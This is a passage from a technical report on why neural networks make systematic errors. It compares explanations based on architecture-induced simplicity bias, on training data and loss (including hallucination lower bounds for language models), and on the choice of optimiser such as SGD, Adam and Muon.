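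This close agreement is striking because, of all the functions that fit the training images, only about one in 10^25 makes three or fewer mistakes on the 100 test images. Mingard and colleagues also found a strong correlation for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews and a small fully connected network on measurements of the ionosphere. Adam and three other variants of SGD gave similar results.

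The proposed explanation is that each function has a region of starting weights from which training reaches it. If one function takes up a trillion times as much of the weight space as another, its region of starting weights is probably larger too, whatever the details of the optimiser. The argument is informal, and it requires functions to differ enormously in how much of the weight space they take up.

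The two methods agreed far less when those differences were smaller. After Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the MNIST training labels, the mean test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the draws from the Gaussian process, but only 24.3% of the training runs. Training on noisy labels therefore often led to functions that random sampling would rarely produce. Optimisers also differed from each other on the original labels, though by less. Adam and Adagrad tended to find similar functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other.

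### Changing which functions a network prefers

If networks generalise because they are biased towards simple functions, weakening that bias should increase their errors. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten-layer tanh networks. Large random weights make such networks chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

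The networks trained on 64 of the 128 possible combinations of seven inputs and were tested on the other 64. Networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 did much better on simple target functions than those with a standard deviation of 8. Both did badly on very complex targets. The difference on simple targets is surprising at first, because even at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were an estimated 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

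That advantage for simple functions was still too small, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. If the probability of each falls like 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to what Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured at a standard deviation of 1. If the probability falls only like 2^(−0.8K), a random network is about 1,000 times as likely to have complexity 100 as complexity 50.

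The training data then rule out most of the wrong functions. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a 0.9^64, or about 0.1%, chance of fitting 64 random examples. Combining such probabilities with the measured probability of each level of complexity gave good predictions of the complexity of the trained networks' functions.

The preference also affected the direction of the errors. When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, the function that training reached most often was typically simpler than the target, whereas at 8 the learned functions were typically more complex. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights and more layers increased the test error of tanh networks.

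But this experiment varied the scale of the starting weights more than the architecture, and that scale also affects gradient descent. In the deep linear networks described earlier, for example, it determined how distinct the stages of learning were. The experiment is good evidence that the preference for simple functions matters, but weaker evidence that the architecture alone causes it.

*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compared architectures by giving networks random weights and computing their outputs on a grid of inputs. It measured the complexity of each network's output in three ways: the frequency of its variation, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. By these measures, almost all ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight scale tested. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units became much more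 complex as their depth or weights increased.

A sine unit with an input weight of 1 computes sin(x), and raising the weight to 10 gives sin(10x), which varies ten times as fast. Multiplying a ReLU unit's weight and offset by 10 makes its output ten times as large but does not change its shape. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered the complexity of the network's function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together, as attention does, raised the complexity, while adding more units per layer had no effect.

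Teney and colleagues also built a network that gives every frequency an equal share. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new data. This is some of the best evidence for the architectural view, because gradient descent did not produce a useful preference for simple functions in every network it could train.

The preference can be a handicap in ordinary networks. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add up a list of whole numbers, take the remainder after division by M, and decide whether it was at most M/2. The smaller M is, the more often the answer changes as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4, but generalised only for M = 10. Some networks with other activation functions generalised for all three values once the researchers multiplied the input to each activation by a suitable constant. Others failed whatever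 the constant, so matching the complexity of the target is not enough for a network to generalise.

Another experiment tested whether such changes affect a network's reliance on shortcuts. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and both the digit's value and the colour's intensity predicted the training label. With a small constant, two-layer networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units relied mostly on colour. With an intermediate constant they learned the digits better, and with a large one their accuracy on digits fell again. The training data were the same throughout, so changing the network alone changed which feature it used.

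The constant may also have affected training, although Teney and colleagues introduced it to avoid side effects on the optimiser. Multiplying a unit's input by 10 also multiplies the gradient for its weights by 10, all else being equal, so each step changes the unit's output much more. A separate test partly addresses this concern. Gradient descent started from a complex function, in an architecture that favours simple ones, and did not end at a complex solution, so the preference does not come only from the starting function.

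The same components had similar effects in untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model. With its standard design, the untrained model generated fairly repetitive sequences. Replacing its activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex. Teney and colleagues suggest that this bias toward repetition could explain why language models tend to repeat themselves, but they did not test whether it persists after training on text.

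### Doubts about larger networks

The comparison between SGD and random sampling relies on Gaussian processes, which match random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide. To check the approximation, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew ten million random networks and recorded how each labelled ten MNIST images. The frequencies agreed very well with those from the Gaussian process, but ten images are a small test. Mingard and colleagues (2021) cite Wenzel and colleagues, who used a different approximation for finite-width networks and found larger differences from SGD.

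The tasks were also easy. Two methods that each label 98% of images correctly must agree on most of them. The agreement went further, with both methods giving similar probabilities to particular combinations of mistakes. But some images may be hard for any reasonable method, in which case the match comes partly from the data. Harder tests need many more training runs, since doubling the size of the test set roughly squares the number required.

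Feature learning raises a more basic problem for the architectural view. In the Gaussian processes used here, the architecture fixes the similarity between any two inputs before training begins. A real network changes its hidden layers as it learns, so its representations of two birds photographed against different backgrounds may become more similar. Defenders of the architectural view can reply that Gaussian processes do about as well as trained networks on standard small data sets, so feature learning cannot be the main reason networks generalise on those data sets.

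This reply does not cover large models. Mingard, Rees and colleagues write that feature learning probably helps explain why neural networks outperform other methods on large data sets. They also think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from the optimiser's biases. Their experiments did not include such models, so the architectural view remains largely untested where feature learning is likely to matter most.

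### Consequences for average error

If training finds weight settings that fit the data in proportion to how often they occur among random weights, the average prediction over many runs is the average over all those settings, weighted the same way. That average depends on the architecture, the data and the distribution of random weights, but not on the optimiser. A systematic error should therefore remain after a switch from SGD to Adam, to full-batch training or to guess-and-check training, which draws random weights until a set fits the data. Changing the architecture could remove the error, as removing the offset did in the two-input unit.

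Some evidence supports the first prediction. Mingard and colleagues (2021) found that the probability of a mistake varied greatly between test images. An image that 90% of runs misclassify has a squared average error of 0.81 and a variance of 0.09, while one that only 10% misclassify has the same variance but a squared average error of 0.01. Because SGD and the Gaussian process gave similar probabilities to the same functions, they must have shared many of the frequent mistakes. The best evidence for the second prediction is the experiment with coloured bands, where changing the network altered its reliance on a shortcut.

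The architectural view is meant to explain why networks generalise at all, not the last few percent of errors. Mingard and colleagues treat how to improve a network that already generalises as a separate question, which they do not claim to answer. Many of the systematic errors of a working model belong to that second question. When they trained the MNIST network with Adam and cross-entropy, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the mean test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. On the clothing images, the error was 2.11% for a fully connected network, 2.25% for a convolutional one and 1.96% for a convolutional one with max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small region.

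All of these figures are small compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But the larger batch more than doubled the remaining errors, while changing the architecture made much less difference. The two comparisons used different data sets and only 100 test images each, so they cannot establish which factor matters more in general. They do show that SGD and random sampling can agree closely on a logarithmic scale even when training settings have a large effect on the remaining errors.

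## The case that errors come from the data and the training objective

SGD and random sampling make many of the same mistakes on handwritten digits, possibly because neither method causes them. If the training data and the loss favour a wrong answer, any method that lowers the loss far enough will produce that answer. This partly explains why classifiers over-predict common classes, since even the most accurate classifier possible does so. Language models are an important test of this view because a recent theorem sets a lower limit on how often some of them state falsehoods, whatever their architecture or optimiser.

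### From generating statements to judging them

Developers first train a language model to predict the text in a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. The loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this loss leads to hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, even when the training text contains no errors.

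Their theorem compares generating statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Half of the statements to be judged come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are random members of E. Any language model can act as the judge if it accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. If J is the share of statements it misjudges, the probability that the model generates a false statement is at least

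2J − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between how often the model generates statements it would accept and how often those statements occur in the source of the training text.

The proof adds two kinds of misjudgement. If the judge accepts 10% of the false statements, each of those accepted has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates them at least 10% of the time in total. If the judge rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the source text, the model must generate rejected statements 30% of the time, give or take the difference δ. Only a small share of these can be valid, at most |V|/|E| in total, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are false. The factor of 2 appears because valid and false statements each make up half of the judging task.

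Suppose a model must give the birthday of someone about whom it has no information. One date is valid and 364 are false. If the model assigns each date a probability of 1/365, every date falls below the cut-off of 1/364 and is classified as false. This misclassifies every valid statement, so J is one half and δ is zero. The lower limit is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost identical to the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

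The limit means little unless δ is small. Suppose the model generates accepted statements 70% of the time, but they make up 80% of the training text. Multiplying their probabilities by a factor slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss with respect to this factor has size δ, so δ is zero at any minimum if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. This is the same kind of matching that the offset in logistic regression produces, and it does not depend on which optimiser finds the minimum.

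A model can avoid errors by giving up a form of calibration, the match between its output probabilities and the distribution of its source text. A model that always answers "I don't know" states no falsehoods, and neither does one that recites its training documents. But both model the source text poorly, because they give almost no probability to most of what it contains.

### Facts that appear only once

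The theorem gives a number only if we know how often the model misjudges statements. Kalai and colleagues work this out for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They use the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question is answered nowhere else in the data.

Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two obscure people once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so the singleton rate is 2/10. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is roughly the probability that the next birthday mentioned would be that of someone new. A model trained on the text has no information about that person's birthday. If it states dates as often as the text does, about 20% of its birthday statements will be false. The singletons only indicate how many other people are missing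 from the data, so these errors need not concern the two obscure people, whose birthdays the model may have memorised.

For N training examples and at least M wrong answers to each question, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

singleton rate − 2/M − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, the minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for a million. For ten thousand examples the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated algorithm exists with an error rate of at most about 20.1% for 100 million examples, so the bound is nearly exact for large data sets. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contained an earlier version of the bound, without questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

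The theorem predicts how often a model errs, but not which wrong answer it gives. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Such errors are mostly variance across repeated answers from one model, but the rate at which they occur is systematic.

### Tests that reward guessing

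Developers usually train a base model further to make it more helpful and accurate, which can break the calibration that the lower limit depends on. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models, and give a different reason why hallucinations persist after further training.

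Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing never lowers the expected score. In a survey of ten widely used tests, Kalai and colleagues found that nine were graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

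One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points, so if a model is 60% confident, guessing has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and abstaining is better. Access to a search engine would not remove the incentive to guess under ordinary grading, because guessing would still raise the expected score whenever the search failed.

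Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives. The survey shows what the tests reward, but they do not report an experiment that changes the grading during training and measures whether hallucinations become rarer. Trying the proposal would be a good test of the explanation, because it changes the objective but not the architecture or optimiser.

The theorem's lower bound nearly disappears when there are about as many valid statements as plausible false ones, because the term |V|/|E| is then close to 1. The theorem also makes no distinction between a biography with one false sentence and a biography with ten, since each counts as one error.

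A more serious objection to using the theorem as evidence for this view is that the theorem takes the rate of misjudgement as given, whatever its cause. One of Kalai and colleagues' examples is a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its only input is "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time because of its architecture. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten attempts, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably. The theorem traces errors to missing data alone only for arbitrary facts.

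Other theorems also identify errors that no algorithm can avoid. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers algorithms that see examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings in it. For some collections of possible languages, an adversary can choose the language and the order of the examples so that a given algorithm never produces a correct string. This worst-case result reveals little about error rates on ordinary text.

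### Probable answers to exact problems

The data can also influence errors on problems that have a single right answer, even when the model has all the facts it needs. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* with rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but 13% when it was an improbable one.

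The probable sentences came from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" McCoy and colleagues made less probable ones by replacing some words with unlikely words of the same length, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of these sentences to make the least probable set. The encoded messages were about equally improbable in all three sets, so the difference in accuracy probably came from the probability of the answers.

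Bayes' rule suggests why. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

For a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every output except the right one, which would make the second irrelevant. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some probability to near misses. Suppose the encoded message seems ten times as likely to stand for "a bridge of their owl" as for "a bridge of their own", but "own" is a thousand times as common in that position. The wrong answer, "own", then comes out a hundred times as likely as the right one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should resemble this calculation, not that models carry it out.

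They tested the prediction by changing one word in each news sentence to a similar but unlikely one. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 both restored the likely word more often than they decoded the sentence correctly. On rot-10, a much rarer cipher, GPT-4 sometimes produced a well-known quotation unrelated to the message, such as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Unlike the invented birthdays, these errors are predictable in content as well as in frequency.

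How often a task appears in text also affects accuracy. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. For numbers, web text mentions the two orders about equally often, and GPT-4's accuracy was 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order.

The follow-up paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Reasoning raised accuracy for both groups but did not narrow the gap between them in percentage points. The model also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

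The effect of task frequency was weaker. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% when it had to use the first letter of each word and 99.9% when it had to use the second. Differences reappeared on harder problems, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the output-probability test on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. The closest newer test is *CipherBank* (2025), which included DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. All the models it tested made many errors on names in two of its ciphers. These errors fit the earlier results, since names are often hard to predict from context, but the test did not compare probable and improbable versions of the same message.

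A perfect next-word predictor would decode every message correctly, because only one answer fits the cipher. The data and objective therefore do not make these errors inevitable. They explain which way a model errs when it has learned the task imperfectly, but not why it fell short.

### Copying the noise in the labels

Image classifiers allow a more direct test, because researchers can put known errors into the training labels. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, labelled the CIFAR-10 photographs as animals or objects, but mislabelled 30% of the cats as objects. They trained a wide residual network, a standard image network, until it fitted every label. On new photographs, the network called roughly 30% of cats objects, while the other animals were largely unaffected, even though no training label had distinguished cats from other animals.

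The network behaved as if it drew each cat's label at random, in the proportions of the training data. The most accurate classifier would instead call every cat an animal, because 70% of cats have that label. In a related test, Nakkiran and Bansal varied the share of mislabelled images in one class. The network's error rate on that class rose roughly in step with that share, whereas the best classifier's would jump from 0 to 100% once more than half of the labels were wrong.

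Distributional generalisation means that a model's outputs on new data have the same distribution as its outputs on the training data, not just the same error rate. The conjecture is that if the same kind of model could learn to sort the inputs into certain groups from the same number of labelled examples, then the predicted labels within each group should occur about as often as they do in the training data. AlexNet, an early image network, identified only 56.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but it labelled 20.9% of dogs as terriers, close to the true share of 22.4%, because it could tell dogs from other things even when it confused the breeds.

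The effect does not depend on gradient descent. Nakkiran and Bansal found it in decision trees and in kernel methods, which classify by similarity to the training examples. They also proved the conjecture, under mild assumptions, for a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. For a new photograph of a cat, that example is usually another cat, whose label is wrong 30% of the time.

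If the label noise were redrawn for each training run, most of this error would be variance, and a majority vote over many runs would usually classify a cat correctly. If every run uses the same faulty labels, the runs may share the mistakes those labels cause.

The pattern of noise came from the data, but whether a network reproduced it depended on its architecture and how long it trained. A fully connected network did not reproduce the pattern, because it could not reliably tell cats from dogs even with correct labels. A residual network whose training stopped early did not reproduce it either, because it had not yet fitted the wrong labels.

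### The amount of data and the choice of feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the amount of data to explain when a network abandons a simple feature for a more complicated one. They compare learning to sending someone the labels of a data set in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule for predicting the labels and then supplies whatever information the rule leaves out. For N examples, the expected total is

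cost of the rule + N × bits still needed per label.

Suppose colour predicts a label correctly 75% of the time, so each label still takes about 0.81 bits to encode, while the shape of a digit predicts the label perfectly. Suppose also that describing the colour rule takes 100 bits and describing the shape rule takes 910. For 500 examples, the colour rule and the labels together take 505 bits, which is less than the shape rule takes. For 2,000 examples they take about 1,720 bits, which is more. The two totals are equal at about 1,000 examples.

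Marty and colleagues tested this on images of coloured digits, which the network had to classify as 0–4 or 5–9. In one version, as in the example, colour was right 75% of the time and shape always. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on shape. In another version, more data encouraged a shortcut. Shape was right only 85% of the time, and colour was useless by itself but determined the label completely when combined with which of 100 small watermarks the image contained. With enough images, the networks switched from shape to this combination, which would fail wherever the watermarks changed.

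To predict when a network would switch from one feature to the other, the researchers measured how hard each feature was to learn. They trained networks on data where only that feature predicted the label, and added up the extra loss on new examples until learning was complete. The number of training images at which this calculation predicted a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with the number at which trained networks switched. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, and used both features for a while.

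This quantitative agreement is impressive, but it covers only a small fully connected network trained with AdamW on artificial images. It also does not separate the effect of the data from that of the learner, because Marty and colleagues define the penalty for a rule by how quickly the network learns it, and a different architecture or optimiser could change that. The cross-entropy loss itself includes no penalty for complicated rules. If networks behave as though it did, the penalty must come from something else, such as the implicit bias of training.

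### When several solutions have the same loss

The view that errors come from the data and objective is most convincing when only one set of predictions minimises the loss. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, every solution that minimises cross-entropy therefore makes the same predictions on all inputs that the training source can produce. The optimiser could then change how fast a model reaches those predictions, but not the predictions themselves.

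With limited data, solutions that fit equally well can make different predictions, as they did in the two-weight example. The loss alone also cannot explain why the networks trained by Shah and colleagues used only the simplest of 50 features when each feature determined the label.

Training loss similarly does not determine which false facts a model hallucinates. Suppose two models make identical predictions on their training text but differ when asked for the birthday of someone who does not appear in it. One spreads its guesses evenly over the year, while the other always answers 1 January. If birthdays are spread evenly, both are right about once in 365 times. Their training loss is identical, although the second model would have a much higher loss on new text about such people because of its unjustified confidence. The first model's errors are mostly variance, whereas the second makes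 the same mistake every time.

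## Whether changing the optimiser changes the errors

A direct way to test how much the optimiser matters is to change it while keeping the data, loss and architecture fixed, and see whether the mistakes change. In the results above, Adam gave a linear classifier a different boundary from gradient descent, but AdamW did not remove the delay in learning a rare class of images. Newer experiments compare SGD with Adam and with Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024 and DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. Others replace gradient descent with random guessing.

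### How Adam and Muon change the weights

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its slope, g. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for recent slopes and v for their squares:

m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g and v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g².

Adam then changes the weight by −η·m/(√v + ε), apart from a correction that matters only early in training. Common settings are β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one weight's slope stays at 10 and another's at 0.001, m/√v is 1 for both, so both weights move by about η per step. Setting β1, β2 and ε to zero gives sign descent, in which every weight moves by exactly η and only the sign of its slope matters.

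In the two-weight example at the start of this report, gradient descent from zero reached the exact solution (1, 2). Both slopes have the same sign, so sign descent keeps the two weights equal and ends near (5/3, 5/3) if its steps gradually shrink. For the new input (2, −1), gradient descent predicts 0 in every run, while sign descent predicts about 1.67.

Muon works on a whole weight matrix at a time. It adds up recent gradients into a matrix B and splits B into modes with the singular value decomposition, B = USVᵀ, where S holds the mode strengths. It then sets every non-zero strength to 1:

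W ← W − η·UVᵀ.

Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Spectral gradient descent is a simplified version of Muon that uses the exact decomposition and only the current gradient.

Suppose the gradient matrix has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), so it has two modes, with strengths 4 and 1. A gradient descent step keeps this ratio. Muon's step has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives both modes strength 1. Sign descent's step has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which contains only the strong mode. If the gradient's rows were instead (4, 0) and (0, 1), the strengths would still be 4 and 1, but sign descent would take the same step as Muon. Adam resembles sign descent, so its treatment of a weak mode also depends on how that mode is spread across the individual weights.

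Without momentum, gradient descent, simplified Adam and Muon are all forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size. They differ in how they measure size. Gradient descent uses the ordinary norm. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), simplified Adam uses the largest change in any single weight, and Muon uses the largest singular value of the change to the weight matrix.

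For a linear classifier on separable data, how a method measures the size of a step determines which margin it widens. Late in training, the loss comes mostly from the examples with the smallest u, the label times the classifier's output, so each step raises the smallest u as fast as a step of its size can. The weights then approach the direction that makes the smallest u as large as possible for weights of a given size. Sign descent measures size by the largest absolute weight, and spectral gradient descent by the largest singular value. With a single training input (1, 2) labelled +1, gradient descent approaches the direction (1, 2) and sign descent approaches (1, 1). As a result, gradient descent labels the input (1, −0.75) as −1, while sign descent labels it +1.

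Full Adam complicates this result because it behaves like gradient descent after extremely long training. Once the slopes are far smaller than ε, its step is roughly η·m/ε, which is proportional to the slope again.

### Learning features in order or all at once

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that Muon is fast because it gives up gradient descent's preference for learning simple solutions first. Their starting point is the two-layer linear network, in which gradient descent learns strong modes before weak ones. Under spectral gradient descent with very small steps and starting weights, the two weights p and q of every unfinished mode grow at the same constant rate. The learned strength of a mode is therefore

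a(t) = min(t², s),

a result they credit to Vasudeva and colleagues. Training also does not slow down near saddle points, because the size of a step no longer depends on the size of the slope.

With strengths 4 and 1, the weak mode is fully learned at t = 1, when the strong mode has reached a quarter of its strength, and the strong mode is fully learned at t = 2. Stopping early therefore causes the opposite error from gradient descent, which would have learned the strong mode and missed most of the weak one. In the canary and salmon example, the prediction for "a salmon can fly" would fall below 0 during training instead of rising to ½, because the mode that separates birds from fish would be fully learned before the stronger ones. If training continues to the end, both methods fit every mode and the difference disappears.

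Dragutinović and colleagues then tested full Muon on a small convolutional network, using MNIST digits with one extra pixel lit in each image. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so a network could learn to identify the digit from either its shape or the pixel. To find out which one a network used, they tested it on images where the pixel was in the position for a different digit.

The network trained with SGD relied on the shape alone for longer than the one trained with Muon. By the end of training, when the shape and the pixel disagreed, the SGD network followed the shape more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Training for 100 epochs instead of ten did not change this for either network. A linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could recover both features from either network, so both networks had learned both features but weighted them differently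 in the output.

This result is some of the clearest evidence that an optimiser can determine which mistakes a network makes, because the architecture was the same and the training data gave no reason to prefer the shape. But the comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the weights trained with Muon also had a weight decay of 0.1, and the description of the SGD runs mentions none.

Neither SGD nor Muon was better at avoiding the shortcut in general. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on ordinary digits without the extra pixel when the pixel was dim, and Muon did when it was bright. A brighter pixel produces larger gradients for the weights attached to it, so it becomes the stronger feature and SGD learns it first. Muon learns both features at similar speeds, which helps when the pixel is bright. The results were similar when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel, and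 Adam could also do worse than SGD. Earlier work had claimed that SGD's simplicity bias makes it rely more on spurious features than Adam or Muon, but this experiment shows that this depends on which feature is stronger. The peak accuracies also overstate how well all the optimisers do, because finding the peaks requires test images without the shortcut.

### Shared structure

In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether a network finds a rule that several tasks have in common. The network had seven input sources and seven outputs, each with its own linear layer, connected by a shared hidden layer. Every source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in a different way, and every output had to produce the same four vectors. During training, each source appeared with only two of the outputs, which left 35 of the 49 pairings unseen.

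The networks trained with SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the right answers for the unseen pairings. Its hidden layer had an approximate rank of four, the smallest that can represent the task, while the spectral network's hidden layer had a much higher effective rank.

The likely reason is that a component of the network used by many pairings receives gradients from all of them. Under gradient descent, it therefore grows faster than components used by only one pairing, and it fits the data before they have grown much. Spectral gradient descent removes this advantage by giving every mode a step of the same size. More training would not correct the errors on unseen pairings, because the training loss is already at its minimum.

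Dragutinović and colleagues extended the theory to a simplified form of attention, in which gradient descent learns one attention head at a time and spectral gradient descent learns all of them together. They then trained small two-layer transformers to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of fixed size, such as 1, 4, 7, 2, 5 for steps of 3. The training data included steps of 1, 2 and 3 in both directions, except for backward steps of 2. The transformer trained with SGD predicted backward steps of 2 nearly as well as forward ones, unlike those trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW.

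SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalisation, or added feed-forward layers between the attention layers. Standard language models have all three. Giving each head fewer dimensions also removed the advantage. The experiment shows that the choice of optimiser can decide whether a transformer finds a shared rule, but it is weak evidence that large language models would generalise better if trained with SGD. Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train them stably with SGD at large scale.

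### Rare words and rare facts

Language models also show why developers stopped using plain gradient descent. Word frequencies in text approximately follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most frequent word occurs in proportion to 1/k. A few words are very common, but the many rare ones together make up a large share of the text. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and divided the words it had to predict into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten.

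To check that the frequencies were responsible, they built an image data set with the same property. It contained the ten ordinary MNIST classes, which have about 5,000 images each, and about 10,000 new classes of five images each. They made the new classes by copying digits and adding a small barcode in one corner. Full-batch gradient descent learned the ordinary classes but made almost no progress on the new ones, which made up half of the data, while Adam learned both. On the original MNIST, both optimisers brought the loss to zero.

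A simplified model explains the difference. Suppose each class has its own weight w and contributes ½w² times its frequency to the loss. A gradient descent step with step size η multiplies w by 1 − η·(frequency). For a class with frequency 0.5, a step size of 2 brings w to zero in one step. For a class with frequency 0.0005, the same step size multiplies w by 0.999, so halving it takes about 693 steps. Raising the step size can't help much, because above 4 the frequent class's weight diverges. Sign descent divides each gradient by its own size, which cancels the frequency, so both weights move by the same amount per step. It eventually overshoots the minimum and oscillates around it.

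Kunstner and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier with one distinct input per class. With very small steps, the loss of a class with frequency π falls in proportion to 1/(πt) under gradient descent, where t is training time, so a class that is 1,000 times rarer takes about 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially and at the same rate for every class.

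The gap also appeared with full-batch training, so the noise from small batches did not cause it. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped less than changing its direction with sign descent, which behaved much like Adam. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD. Most of these comparisons use training loss, which can fall because a model memorises a few examples, but the GPT-2 model showed a similar pattern on text it had not seen.

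AdamW did not remove the delay for a rare image class, but this does not contradict these results, because Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay relative to the rest of the training set.

Wang and colleagues found that language models learn rare facts better when trained with Muon than with Adam. They trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, a few of whom appeared very often in the training data and most only rarely. Muon, Adam and SGD with momentum all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often. On the rest, Muon did best, followed by Adam. Muon's results also varied less between runs.

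Muon's gain over Adam came mainly from the weight matrices that earlier research identifies as the model's store of facts: the feed-forward layers and the value and output matrices of attention. After 10,000 steps on ordinary web text, a model of the same size reached a validation loss of 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the feed-forward, value and output matrices gave 3.59. Using it only for the query and key matrices, which determine which words attend to which, gave 3.89.

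To explain this, Wang and colleagues analysed a single matrix that links each subject to a fact about it. Frequent facts produce stronger modes in the gradient, but Muon gives every mode the same step. They proved that Muon learns frequent and rare facts almost equally well if the vectors representing different facts are at right angles. Adam does so for only some choices of these vectors, as in the two-by-two example above.

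Muon's equal steps can explain both its success with rare facts and its failure with unseen pairings. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so there is no common rule to miss, and learning every fact at the same speed reduces errors. The task with seven sources depended on a common rule, which gradient descent found because the shared component grew fastest. Muon's advantage is also limited to people who appear in the training data. It doesn't help with people who never appear, whose birthdays account for the lower limit on hallucination that Kalai and colleagues proved.

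### Training without gradients

If the optimiser had little effect on errors, networks found without gradient descent should generalise about as well as those trained with it. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes an early comparison of 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient methods on the same image network. With every method, the network generalised far better than a linear model, although the results were not identical.

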